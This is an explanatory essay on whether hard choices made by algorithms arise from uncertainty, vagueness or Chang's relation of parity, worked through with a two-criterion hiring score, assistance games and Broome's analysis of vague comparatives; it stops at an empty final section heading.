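# Whether hard decisions by algorithms come from uncertainty, vagueness or parity

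## What a hard case is and how an algorithm ranks options

A hard case is a comparison in which neither option seems better, yet the two do not seem equally good. Philosophers have mostly discussed hard cases using choices in one person's life, such as between a career in law and a career in music, but they also arise in decisions that organisations now leave to software. The philosopher Ruth Chang notes in *Human in the Loop!* (2024) that banks' algorithms have for years decided who qualifies for a mortgage, and she expects software that chooses for people, rather than advising them, to spread. If some of those choices have neither a best option nor a tie, it is not obvious what the software should do.

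Hard cases have three competing explanations. The first is uncertainty, which means that somebody lacks a fact that would settle the comparison, perhaps a fact about what matters more. The second is vagueness, which means that the standard of comparison has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and the options fall among them. The third is parity, Chang's name for a proposed fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. The explanation an engineer accepts affects what they build, because one who accepts uncertainty will look for data, while one who accepts vagueness may want to tighten a definition.

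### Hard, important, painful, slow

In a hard choice, as Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) describes it, one option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in others, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Many choices that people call hard do not fit this description. Chang's example is cutting off your own arm to save your life, which is horrible to do but clearly the better option.

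A hard case can have high or low stakes. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives an example of each. In one, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre has to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his elderly mother. In the other, someone is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Wang counts both as hard, although a coin toss seems fine for the holiday and badly out of place for the student. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* similarly argues that which decisions people should hand to AI systems depends on the structure of the choice and the values in it, and that the size of the stakes does not settle the question.

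A decision can also be hard for software because the answer takes too long to compute. Finding the shortest route for a van with sixty deliveries can take a computer a very long time because there are so many possible orders. But of any two routes, either one is shorter or they are the same length, so the difficulty disappears with enough computing time.

Chang also sets aside choices that are hard only because the chooser lacks information, but philosophers who favour the uncertainty account think that all hard cases are of that kind. In *Human in the Loop!* she goes further and defines hard choices as choices between options that are on a par, which decides the dispute in advance. The word "seem" in the definition of a hard case leaves the dispute open, since things can seem a certain way because of a missing fact, a vague word or the options themselves.

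### Covering considerations, trichotomy and completeness

Comparing two things requires a respect in which to compare them. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* points out that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball; it has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass. She calls this respect a *covering consideration*. Her earlier *Introduction* (1997) to a collection of essays on the subject gives the example of choosing between two philosophers, where philosophical talent matters for filling a post in the department and dress sense matters for awarding the title of "Nattiest Philosopher". For an employer comparing applicants, the covering consideration is something like goodness as a hire, which has components such as productivity and teamwork. A covering consideration applies only to certain kinds of things. The number four is not the kind of thing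 that could be tasty, so it can't be compared with a fried egg for tastiness. Chang calls this formal failure noncomparability, and it has little practical interest.

Most writers assume the *trichotomy* claim, that if two options are comparable, then one is better than the other or they are equally good. Chang holds that this claim needs an argument and is not part of what "comparable" means. Suppose somebody recognises only two relations, better and worse. He tastes two identical bowls of ice cream, finds that neither is better, and declares them incomparable. He has overlooked the relation "equally good", and other people could reason with him about it. Those who recognise three relations might likewise have overlooked a fourth. The example shows only that a definition cannot rule out a fourth relation, not that one exists.

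Decision theory has a related axiom, *completeness*, which requires that an agent, given any two options, prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Trichotomy is less demanding in one way. It concerns only comparable options, so a person can accept it and still hold that some pairs are not comparable.

The terms *incommensurable* and *incomparable* are often confused. Options or values are incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement. The term goes back to the Greek discovery that the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure in whole numbers. Options are incomparable when no positive relation of value holds between them, so that one can only list the ways in which they are not related. Options without a common unit can still be ranked. Chang argues that justice and mercy have no common unit, yet a state's policy of proportional punishment does more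 for its political legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy over one parking ticket. Incomparable options, however, are always incommensurable, because a common unit would make them comparable.

Writers use "incommensurable" in different ways, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in 2025, applies the word to any two items when neither is better and they are not equally good, and Wang does the same. Joseph Raz, whose work in the 1980s shaped much of the discussion, treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. The claim that hard choices involve incommensurability can therefore mean different things, depending on the writer.

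### From several criteria to one score

Engineers often deal with conflicting criteria by adding them up. Wang describes a self-driving car's planning module that scores each candidate path by a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, then takes the path with the best score. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk on the road.

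Wang's other example is the allocation of donor livers in the United States, where Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies on historical registry data. One policy ranks all candidates in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Someone has to set the penalty, which determines how much extra transport is acceptable to reach a sicker patient. The rule can then rank candidates whenever an organ arrives. The researchers reported each policy's simulated effects on deaths, regional differences and transport distance, and left the choice to the policy community.

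A hiring example with two criteria is small enough to follow by hand. An employer scores applicants out of ten on productivity and on teamwork. Candidate A has 9 for productivity and 4 for teamwork; candidate B has 5 and 8. Let *w* be the weight on productivity, a number between 0 and 1, so that teamwork gets the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. Then the totals are:

- A: 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 5*w*
- B: 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*

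The weight *w* sets how many points of teamwork a point of productivity is worth: one at *w* = 0.5, and one and a half at *w* = 0.6. A is four points ahead on productivity and four behind on teamwork, so the candidates tie at *w* = 0.5, with 6.5 each. A wins at any higher weight, and B wins at any lower one.

The example assumes that the scores are accurate, which in practice they may not be. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a talk in which Chang criticised using a measurable proxy for the thing of value, as when a hiring algorithm looks for applicants whose CVs match those of current staff. A bad proxy can ruin a hiring system, but that is a separate problem, because A and B would be hard to compare even if the four scores were perfect.

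An *objective function* is a rule that gives each option a single number, which the algorithm then maximizes or minimizes. The employer's formula is one if its weight is fixed, and so is a neural network that rates each applicant with a single number. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the program ranks every pair as better, worse or equal, however different the options are and however the designer arrived at the formula. As Wang states, an overall reward function presupposes the axiom of completeness. A designer who chooses a single score therefore accepts completeness, probably without thinking about it.

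### The small improvement test

Suppose the employer compares A and B and can't say that either is the better hire. They might be equally good. The usual test is to improve one of them slightly and compare again. If the two were equal, even a slight improvement should make that candidate the better hire.

*Hard Choices* sets out the reasoning in steps, all of them relative to one covering consideration:

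1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

Suppose A and B were equally good. Then anything better than A would also be better than B. Since A+ is better than A, it would be better than B, but by step 3 it is not. So A and B are not equally good. By step 1, neither is better than the other, so none of the three usual relations holds between them.

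Chang's example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. Both are delicious, and neither tastes better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still does not taste better than the sorbet. (If one dollop is too little for you to notice, you can add another.) Before Chang, Leonard Savage used a similar idea in 1954 as a behavioural test to distinguish preference from indifference, and Ronald de Sousa turned it into an argument in 1974. Chang cites empirical work by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that people do make such judgments.

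The improvement has to be in the relevant respect. A fifty-pound note tucked into A's application makes the application more attractive, but it does not make A a better hire, so we cannot learn how A and B compare from an employer who is unmoved by the money.

Let A+ be a candidate with 9.4 for productivity and 4 for teamwork. Her total is 4 + 5.4*w*. With *w* fixed at 0.5, A and B tie at 6.5 and A+ gets 6.7, so the program ranks A+ above B. The same happens with any single score, because a number higher than one of two equal numbers is also higher than the other. Every tie such a program reports is therefore a case of equality, and a slight improvement breaks it.

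A designer might try to fix this by treating small differences, say anything under 0.3, as ties. A+ and B then tie, but so do A+ and A, even though A+ is clearly better than A because she is more productive and no worse at teamwork. At a weight of 0.5, A and B have the same total, so any margin wide enough to make A+ tie with B also makes her tie with A.

### Three specimens

The test is logically valid, so any disagreement must be about its premises. An employer can fail to find A+ better than B without it being false that A+ is better, as three cases show.

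A clinic's software compares immediate surgery with monitoring for a patient who has a small tumour, using years of good health as the covering consideration. Surgery is clearly better if the tumour grows fast and monitoring is clearly better if it grows slowly, but nobody knows the growth rate. Neither option seems better, even if a new technique shortens the recovery from surgery by one day. This is a case of uncertainty, because surgery may well be better all along and a reliable prognosis would settle which option is better.

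A social media platform prohibits "harassment". One evening a user sends a stranger seven sneering replies, without threats or slurs, and the platform has to decide whether removing the latest reply or leaving it up fits the rule better. The moderators have every word and time stamp, but more information would not help, because the word "harassment" has no sharp boundary. They would be just as stuck if there had been six replies. Similarly, counting the hairs of a man who is borderline bald does not settle whether he is bald (the comparison is from the Stanford Encyclopedia).

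The disputed kind of hard case is a comparison between two very different candidates for a job. In her *Introduction*, Chang imagines an appointments committee comparing the philosophical talent of Eunice, a metaphysician, and Janice, a moral philosopher. After reading their work closely, consulting experts and deliberating at length, the committee concludes that neither is more talented, and a small improvement in one of them would not change its mind. Chang thinks the committee has evidence for this judgment and is not merely at a loss. A defender of uncertainty will answer that the committee should distrust its judgment when a comparison is this difficult. A defender of vagueness will point to the term "philosophical talent", which covers originality, insight and clarity in no fixed proportion. Gustafsson (2013) holds that the small improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons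 might be indeterminate, meaning they have no definite answer for the argument to start from.

So the same pattern of responses appears in the clinic, on the platform and in the committee room. The small improvement test is good at detecting false ties, but it can't identify what produced those responses from the responses alone.

### A range of weights

The employer's formula can reproduce the pattern if the employer uses a range of weights instead of a single one. Suppose the employer allows any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so that a point of productivity is worth between two thirds of a point and one and a half points of teamwork. One candidate then ranks above another only if her total is higher at every weight in the range.

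| Weight on productivity | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.00 | 6.16 | 6.80 |
| 0.5 | 6.50 | 6.70 | 6.50 |
| 0.6 | 7.00 | 7.24 | 6.20 |

A+ scores higher than A at every weight, by between 0.16 and 0.24. A scores higher than B only at weights above 0.5, and A+ scores higher than B only at weights above roughly 0.476. The improvement lowers the weight at which the option overtakes B, but that weight stays within the range, so neither A nor A+ beats B at every weight, and B does not beat either of them at every weight. A single weight cannot produce this pattern without a margin for ties. With a suitable margin it can, but only if B's total falls between those of A and A+, as it does at a weight of 0.48. Wang describes a similar model, in which several scoring rules with slightly different weights have to agree.

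A large enough improvement does settle which candidate is better. If A's teamwork score rose from 4 to 5.4, she would beat B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Raising only her productivity score could not achieve this, because at a weight of 0.4 she would need a score above 11 on a scale that stops at 10.

The arithmetic does not determine what the range from 0.4 to 0.6 represents. If hard cases come from uncertainty, one weight in the range is correct, but the employer does not know which. If they come from vagueness, "goodness as a hire" is too imprecise to determine a single weight, and each number in the range is a *sharpening*, an admissible way of making the phrase exact. If they come from parity, the employer may know all there is to know and mean something perfectly clear by the phrase, and the range roughly represents how two candidates differ in value without either being better.

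## Hard cases as uncertainty

On the uncertainty account, the weight *w* has a correct value, just as the tumour in the clinic has a growth rate, so either A or B is the better hire, or they are exactly equal. Chang rejects this explanation, though in *Hard Choices* she calls it perhaps the most widely accepted one, while Wang calls it a minority position.

Anyone who believes in a ranking that careful people cannot find needs a reason to think it exists. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) offer one based on the logic of words like "better" and "healthier". They argue that if two things can each be assessed for some quality, then one has more of it or they have it equally. Without this principle, some inferences that seem obviously valid would fail. For example, if A is a good hire and B is not, it seems to follow that A is a better hire than B, but this would not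 follow if the two could be incomparable. Even if the principle is correct, it implies only that one of two things is better or they are equally good. It does not show which of these is true or how anybody could find out.

### What the chooser may not know

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, separates ignorance of ordinary facts from ignorance of what matters. An investor choosing between two shares wants the higher return but doesn't know which share will give it. A donor choosing between Save the Children and Greenpeace may be unsure whether saving a child's life matters more than protecting the oceans. When software decides for other people, what matters may be unknown because the software lacks information about what those people want or because its designers don't know which moral theory is right.

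Engineers use probabilities to handle uncertainty about ordinary facts. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the example of a customer who asks an online shop to refund a product they say is defective. The shop can refund the money, refuse, or ask for the product back and inspect it. The best action depends on whether the product is defective and whether the customer is telling the truth. The standard method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. Shipping the product back costs two euros, so inspection makes sense when the information is worth more than that.

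### What it is worth to know the weight

The employer can treat *w* in the same way. If every value from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely, each candidate's expected total is her total at the average weight, 0.5, because her total changes linearly with *w*. That gives 6.5 for A, 6.5 for B and 6.7 for A+.

An employer who maximizes the expected score should therefore be indifferent between A and B, but should hire A+ over B. A+ is the better candidate only if *w* is above roughly 0.476, which has a probability of about 62 per cent. So the employer should hire A+ even without knowing whether A+ is better than B.

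Now suppose the employer can find out *w* before she chooses between A and B.

- If *w* is above 0.5, she hires A. The average weight in that half of the range is 0.55, which gives A an expected total of 6.75.
- If *w* is below 0.5, she hires B. The average weight in that half is 0.45, which gives B an expected total of 6.65.

The two halves are equally likely, so her expected score is 6.7 if she learns *w* first and 6.5 if she does not. The information is worth 0.2 points, so she should be willing to give up anything less than that to get it. Learning only whether *w* is above or below 0.5 would give her the same gain. If the choice is between A+ and B, the same information is worth only about 0.12 points, because A+ already has the higher expected score.

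This calculation explains why people say they can't tell whether A+ is better than B, but it also implies that any slight improvement should settle which one they choose. Wang thinks that Sartre's student would still have no preference if he could contribute slightly more to the fight against the Nazis. A defender of the uncertainty view can answer that the student has no definite probabilities. Suppose the employer can't say whether the average weight is nearer 0.45 or 0.55. At 0.45, B leads A+ by 6.65 to 6.43, and at 0.55, A+ leads B by 6.97 to 6.35, so the improvement no longer settles the choice. But then the employer has no single expected score for each candidate, and her choices violate completeness even though she believes that a correct ranking exists.

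### Machines that learn what people want

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a game between a human and a robot that doesn't know what the human wants. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible value of θ, and revises it as it watches the human act.

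In their example, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so θ works as *w* does in the hiring formula. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the robot begins with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and expects the human to make two staples if θ is below one third. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ lies between 0 and one third, with an average of one sixth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot has nothing more to learn, it does best by acting as if the average were the true value, which is the same rule that gave A+ her 6.7. The robot therefore makes staples, because at one sixth 90 staples are worth 75, the mixed batch 50 and 90 paperclips 15.

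The human also has a reason to teach. If θ is 0.49, she gets 1.02 from making two staples and 1 from making one of each. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each would lead it to make the mixed batch, worth 50. She does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain about 4 later. A robot that assumed she was making what she liked best would misinterpret her choice.

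An assistant could learn the employer's weight in a similar way. If she knows her own weight and the assistant sees her choose B over A, it can infer that *w* is below 0.5, and that single observation is worth the full 0.2.

However, the game assumes that the human knows her own weight, *w*. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call her a "full information agent" and use this assumption to make the game exponentially easier to compute. So the game can explain why a machine finds the choice between A and B hard, but not why the employer does, because if she knew *w* she would see that one candidate was better or that they were exactly tied. If, like the machine, she does not know *w*, her choices are weaker evidence of it.

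Goodman's objection to the method is more radical. He argues that people have nothing like a reward function, because what they value depends partly on reasons they create when they choose, and a machine can't learn those reasons from earlier behaviour. This objection would be serious, but it assumes Chang's theory of hard choices, so a defender of uncertainty has no reason to accept it.

### Not knowing which moral theory is right

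In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord extend expected value to moral theories. They multiply how choiceworthy an option is according to each theory by the probability that the theory is correct, then add up the results. When the theories share a scale, the best option is the one with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

Suppose the designers of a liver-allocation system are 60 per cent confident that only the total years of life saved matter and 40 per cent confident that the sickest patients should come first. A local allocation rule scores 10 on the first theory and 3 on the second, while a national rule scores 6 and 8. Weighted by confidence, the local rule wins by 7.2 to 6.8. But if the designers double every score on the second theory, the national rule wins by 10 to 8.4, and neither theory determines how many of its points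 equal one of the other's. For theories with no common scale, MacAskill and his co-authors propose adjusting the scores so that they have the same variance on each theory.

Certainty about morality might not get rid of hard cases. Wang imagines ethics experts who agree, with complete certainty, on which values matter and that no single set of exact weights is correct. They have no moral uncertainty left, but they still find some choices hard. A defender of uncertainty would reply that correct weights do exist, so the experts are certain of something false. The example shows that moral uncertainty and hard cases are different ideas, but to show that hard cases would remain even with moral knowledge, Wang has to assume that the experts are right.

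### Authority over one's own tastes

Chang's main argument against the uncertainty account uses the choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, because there the chooser seems to have nothing left to find out. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Your own judgment settles which dessert tastes better to you right now.
2. You can judge that neither dessert tastes better, with or without whipped cream on the pie.
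3. So there is no hidden fact about which tastes better, or about their being equally tasty, for you to be ignorant of.
4. So ignorance does not make this choice hard, and it may not be what makes other choices hard.

Chang adds a case with higher stakes, in which a patient has to choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. She argues that the patient has authority over which is more painful, and can still judge that neither is less painful and that the two are not equally painful.

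One reply to step 1 is that people misread their own preferences. Goodman cites the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who report that people give systematically different answers when they choose between options and when they price them. Both methods should reveal the same preference, so at least one of the answers can't be authoritative. But this doesn't help the uncertainty account much. Lichtenstein and Slovic conclude that people often construct a preference while answering, and if so, there was no earlier preference to misread.

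Chang assumes that you are functioning normally, but she allows for smaller errors in your judgment by letting you add cream until you notice the improvement. However, you may be much better at comparing pie with pie than pie with sorbet. Suppose you can detect a difference of a tenth of a point between two slices of pie, but between pie and sorbet the difference must be a whole point before you can detect it. You would notice that cream worth half a point improved the pie, but you still might not be able to tell whether it now tasted better than the sorbet. You would respond just as Chang describes, although one dessert might in fact taste better to you.

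Her best answer, I think, would be to ask what that undetected half point could consist in.

If you taste both desserts attentively and neither seems better, it is hard to see how one could taste better to you at that moment. This argument is persuasive for desserts but less so for the pain case, because nobody can feel a week of severe pain and a year of headaches side by side, so the patient has to rely on memory and imagination.

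Step 2 also has a problem, because someone who says "neither tastes better" may have judged that neither does, or may have failed to reach a judgment. The uncertainty account predicts such failures, so only the first case supports Chang's conclusion.

Step 4 moves from desserts to choices in which the chooser has no such authority. The employer's judgment doesn't make A a good hire, and next year's results could prove her wrong. Chang replies that people don't need knowledge to act, only practical certainty, which is enough confidence given what is at stake. On the way to work you can be practically certain that you turned off the kitchen lights, but you would need more confidence that you hadn't left a baby in the car. Chang thinks people can likewise be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good, although she accepts that this is harder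 when the stakes are high. But people have often gone home and found the lights off, so they know roughly how far to trust their confidence about them. Nobody has a comparable record of checking whether one career really was neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another.

### The fully informed chooser

Another argument against the uncertainty account starts from a chooser who knows everything relevant. Goodman turns it into a test by asking whether the choice would still be hard if we had perfect knowledge of both the facts and the values. If it would, something other than ignorance makes it hard. Wang applies a similar test to Sartre's student, who still finds the choice hard even if he can predict exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how much better off his mother would be if he stayed.

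The student in this example knows all the consequences, but that is not full information. Wang says the remaining difficulty is how the student should weight the two values, and a defender of the uncertainty view will reply that this is what the student doesn't know. To remove that ignorance too, we have to imagine a student who knows the correct weights, if there are any. If they exist, he can work out which option is better, and the choice is no longer hard. If they don't, he knows that too, and the choice may stay hard. We can't decide which student to imagine without first deciding whether correct weights exist, which is the question the test was supposed to answer.

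The argument challenges the uncertainty account, because its defenders have to say how someone could learn the weights. In the tumour case this would take a reliable prognosis, and in the refund case an inspection of the product. If "a good hire" just means someone who raises the team's output, the employer could study past hires and estimate how much productivity and teamwork each contribute. An assistant that doesn't know its user's priorities can ask her. Uncertainty plainly explains hard cases like these, where somebody can name a finding that would settle the comparison. But if the employer has all the records and still doesn't know how much teamwork should count, knowing *w* is still worth 0.2 points in the calculation, and she has no idea how to learn it. Some philosophers would say that she doesn't know where the boundary of a vague standard lies. On this view, vagueness is itself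 a kind of ignorance.

### Incomplete preferences in recent systems

Researchers now use the name "assistance games" for games in which a machine helps a person whose goals it has to learn. Much recent work lets the machine be uncertain about more things but keeps a single numerical reward. Earlier experiments typically had around ten possible rewards or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an environment with about 10^400 possible rewards, but the human and the assistant still share one reward function. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person's preferences can change from round to round, but within each round every pair of actions has one numerical reward. Like any single score, these rewards cannot represent someone for whom neither of two options is better, even after a small improvement to one of them.

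Benavoli and colleagues model such a person as having two measures of value and, when forced to choose, combining them with a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. Suppose the employer's weight averages 0.5 and falls between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95 per cent of the time. She will choose A+ over A every time, because A+ scores higher at any weight she would use, but she will choose A+ over B only about 68 per cent of the time. A machine that assumes one fixed weight will treat her reversals as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the machine also treats its own estimate of her values as certain, it will never leave the decision to her. They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and they criticise the usual way of collecting preference data for language models because it forces annotators to pick one option.

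Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add that answer to the training data. Their annotators can prefer the first option, prefer the second, be indifferent, or label the pair incomparable. The model learns a separate score for each objective, and the "incomparable" label becomes more likely as the differences between the options on each objective spread further apart. The spread is wide between A and B, because A is four points ahead on productivity and four behind on teamwork. It is narrow between A+ and A, because A+ is only 0.4 ahead on productivity and level on teamwork. The extra label makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a convex loss function, so a training algorithm can get stuck on a suboptimal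 solution.

They also point out that people may call two options incomparable for different reasons. An annotator may have incomplete data or an ambiguous question, or she may see a real conflict between the objectives. Existing methods usually discard such answers whatever the reason. Drago and colleagues model only the conflict, but an annotator who just lacks information can choose the same label. Wang doubts that asking people to be more careful would fix this, because telling incommensurability apart from uncertainty or indifference takes conceptual training that most respondents don't have.

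## Hard cases as vagueness in the criteria

If the employer has complete records and still can't say whether A or B is the better hire, the phrase "better hire" may be too vague to settle the comparison. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, names a dozen philosophers who explain hard cases this way, although she finds it the least plausible explanation.

### The sorites paradox

A hundred sneering replies to one stranger in an evening are harassment. One reply fewer seems to make no difference, so 99 replies are harassment too, and so are 98. After 99 such steps, we conclude that a single sneering reply is harassment, which is false. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap because an early version removed grains from a heap one at a time. The same reasoning can be applied to rules that require software to be "safe" or "fair".

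A vague adjective doesn't always have a vague comparative. As Chang points out, "long" is vague but "longer than" is not, since we can compare two planks without deciding what counts as long. "Better hire than", however, seems vague. A candidate with 9 for productivity and 10 for teamwork is better than B, who has 5 and 8, because she is ahead on both. It is hard to believe that lowering her teamwork score by a hundredth of a point could stop her from being better than B. But after a thousand such steps she has 0 for teamwork and is worse than B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

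### Three accounts of vagueness

A theory of vagueness has to explain what is wrong with the claim that one reply, or a hundredth of a point, never makes a difference.

*Supervaluationism* considers all the acceptable ways of making a vague word exact, which are called its sharpenings. One sharpening of "harassment" might put the boundary at four replies and another at nine. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. A hundred replies are harassment on every sharpening, so they are harassment. Seven are harassment on some sharpenings but not others, so they are neither definitely harassment nor definitely not. Because every sharpening has a boundary, it is true that some single reply makes the difference, but this isn't true of any particular reply. Critics find this hard to accept, because we normally expect a true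 "either this or that" statement to have at least one true part.

According to *epistemicism*, harassment begins at one exact number of replies, but nobody can find out what that number is. On this view, every borderline statement is either true or false, but we can never know which.

*Metaphysical vagueness* is vagueness in the world itself. Chang's example is a water droplet near the edge of a cloud. On the version she describes, there are several complete ways the world could be, the droplet is part of the cloud in only some of them, and it is unsettled which one is actual. She calls the idea highly controversial. If it applies to hiring, more exact words would not help the employer, because how much productivity matters compared with teamwork would itself be unsettled.

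### "Better than" on every sharpening

The range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6 fits supervaluationism well. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), the philosopher John Broome discusses a similar model from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen considered how to compare social arrangements that benefit different people when nobody can say exactly how much weight each person's good should get. He allowed a range of weights for each person and counted one arrangement as better than another if it ranked higher under every combination of weights. Broome suggests treating each set of weights as a sharpening of "better than".

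In the hiring example, each *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 is then a sharpening of "better hire than", with these results:

- "A is better than B" is true at weights above 0.5 and false at the others, so it is neither true nor false.
- "B is better than A" is true at weights below 0.5 and false at the others, so it is neither true nor false.
- "A and B are equally good" is true only at 0.5, so it is neither true nor false.
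- "A is better than B, worse than B or equally good" is true at every weight, so it is true.

Trichotomy is therefore still true, although none of its three relations determinately holds between A and B. The small improvement argument fails on this reading. Its first step, that A is neither better nor worse than B, holds only at a weight of exactly 0.5. Its third step, that A+ is not better than B, holds only at weights up to about 0.476. No weight makes both true, so their conjunction is false on every sharpening. But neither step is false on its own, which may be why people accept both.

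Someone could weaken the first and third steps by claiming only that the comparisons they reject are *not true*, leaving open whether they are false. The weakened steps are correct, but they show only that no relation determinately holds. Whether that makes A and B incomparable depends on how incomparability is defined. Constantinescu (2011) contrasts two accounts in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*. On Joseph Raz's account, two options are incomparable when it is false that any of the three relations holds, while on Broome's it is indeterminate which one holds.

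Philosophers also dispute whether different weights are sharpenings at all. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the view that they come from vagueness. As Chang reports his argument, when people don't know how to trade off the components of a value, we have an initial reason to suspect vagueness, and anyone who rejects that explanation has to show why it fails. Chang replies that trade-offs are a normal subject of moral argument. Two people who disagree about how much equality matters to justice hold rival views of justice, rather than just making a vague word precise in different ways. Similarly, an employer who uses a weight of 0.4 may disagree with one who uses 0.6 about what makes someone a good hire. But this reply works best when each employer has reasons for her number. If one employer can't find any reason to prefer 0.52 to 0.48, it is hard to see these weights as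 rival views.

### Broome's line of options

So far, vagueness is only a possible explanation of hard cases. Broome (1997) makes the stronger claim that vagueness rules out cases in which it is definitely false that either option is better and definitely false that they are equally good. If he is right, neither parity nor incomparability can explain the comparison of A and B.

Broome compares a fixed standard with a continuous line of other things, each better than the next. In one example, the standard is Stonehenge and the other things are churches, compared by how impressive they are. He thinks St Peter's in Rome is more impressive than Stonehenge and the gospel chapel in Stoke Pewsey is not, but that for some churches in between the question has no determinate answer. The line may include imaginary churches, since real ones don't form a continuum. Piggins and Salles (2007) set up a similar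 comparison between two job candidates, keeping one candidate's research fixed while varying his teaching.

Let B be the standard, and let the candidates in the line all score 9 for productivity, with teamwork scores that run from 10 down to 0. A is the candidate who scores 4 for teamwork.

| Teamwork score | Weights from 0.4 to 0.6 at which she beats B | "She is better than B" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | all | true |
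| 5 | above 0.429 | neither true nor false |
| 4 (A) | above 0.5 | neither true nor false |
| 3 | above 0.556 | neither true nor false |
| 1 | none | false |

The middle zone runs from a score of 2 to about 5.33. At most one candidate on the line can be exactly as good as B. If A were exactly as good as B, everybody above her on the line would be better than B and everybody below her would be worse, so there would be no middle zone.

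Broome distinguishes two kinds of zone that the middle could be. If it is *hard*, it is false that the candidates in it are better than B and false that B is better than they are. If it is *soft*, each of these claims is neither true nor false. The table uses the soft reading. Sen's rule by itself fits either reading, because it specifies when one option is better than another but not what to conclude when neither is ahead on every set of weights.

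To rule out a hard zone, Broome relies on what he calls the *collapsing principle*. Applied to hiring, it states that if it is false that B is better than a candidate, and not false that she is better than B, then she is better than B. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the line has a hard zone.
2. "Better than B" seems vague, so the top edge of the zone should be blurred. Just above the zone there should be candidates for whom it is neither true nor false that they are better than B.
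3. Take one of these candidates. It is false that B is better than she is, because this is already false of the weaker candidates inside the zone.
4. It is not false that she is better than B. So by the collapsing principle, she is better than B.
5. She is therefore not a borderline case, and neither is anyone else near the top edge. The edge is sharp. The same reasoning makes the bottom edge sharp.
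6. Nobody can detect such an edge, and Broome doesn't believe that ordinary comparatives have undetectable edges.
7. So the line has no hard zone. Throughout the middle, it is vague which of the two is better.

One could escape the argument by denying step 2. Broome imagines a hard-liner who thinks that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, a rule with no vagueness in it. He asks her to consider good fortune that could go either to someone who would barely notice it or to someone it would lift out of severe poverty. The second outcome is plainly better, but to see this she has to weigh one person's good against another's. Once she does, she will meet cases where it is unclear how much each should count.

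If Broome's argument works, it is misleading to describe hard cases as philosophers often do, by saying that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good. Broome says he has written this himself, but he now thinks that neither claim is strictly true.

### What the soft zone still costs

Intuitively, a candidate with a 5 for teamwork has a stronger claim to be better than B than a candidate with a 3 does. Broome can explain this. Every weight that puts the candidate with a 3 above B also puts the candidate with a 5 above B, and some weights put only the candidate with a 5 above B. He proposes that this makes it *more true* that the candidate with a 5 is better than B.

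But Broome can't measure how true a claim is by the share of weights that support it. The candidate with a 5 beats B on about 86 per cent of the range and loses on about 14 per cent. If those shares were degrees of truth, the claim that she is better than B would be truer than the claim that B is better. Under a general version of the collapsing principle, which Broome also accepts, she would then simply be better. By the same reasoning, everyone in the zone except A, whose split is exactly even, would be simply better or worse than B, and the zone would shrink to a point. Broome therefore holds that the two opposing claims can't be ranked by how true they are, even though each becomes more or less true as we move along the line.

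Near the top of the zone, a candidate with 5.3 for teamwork beats B on more than 98 per cent of the range, so it seems nearly true that she is better. Broome has to deny this, because a nearly true claim is surely truer than a nearly false one, and the collapsing principle would then apply. So as the teamwork score falls past about 5.33, the claim goes from true to not even nearly true. Broome finds such a sudden drop hard to believe, but he accepts it because a hard zone would require a bigger one, from true to false.

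### Is the slightest advantage enough?

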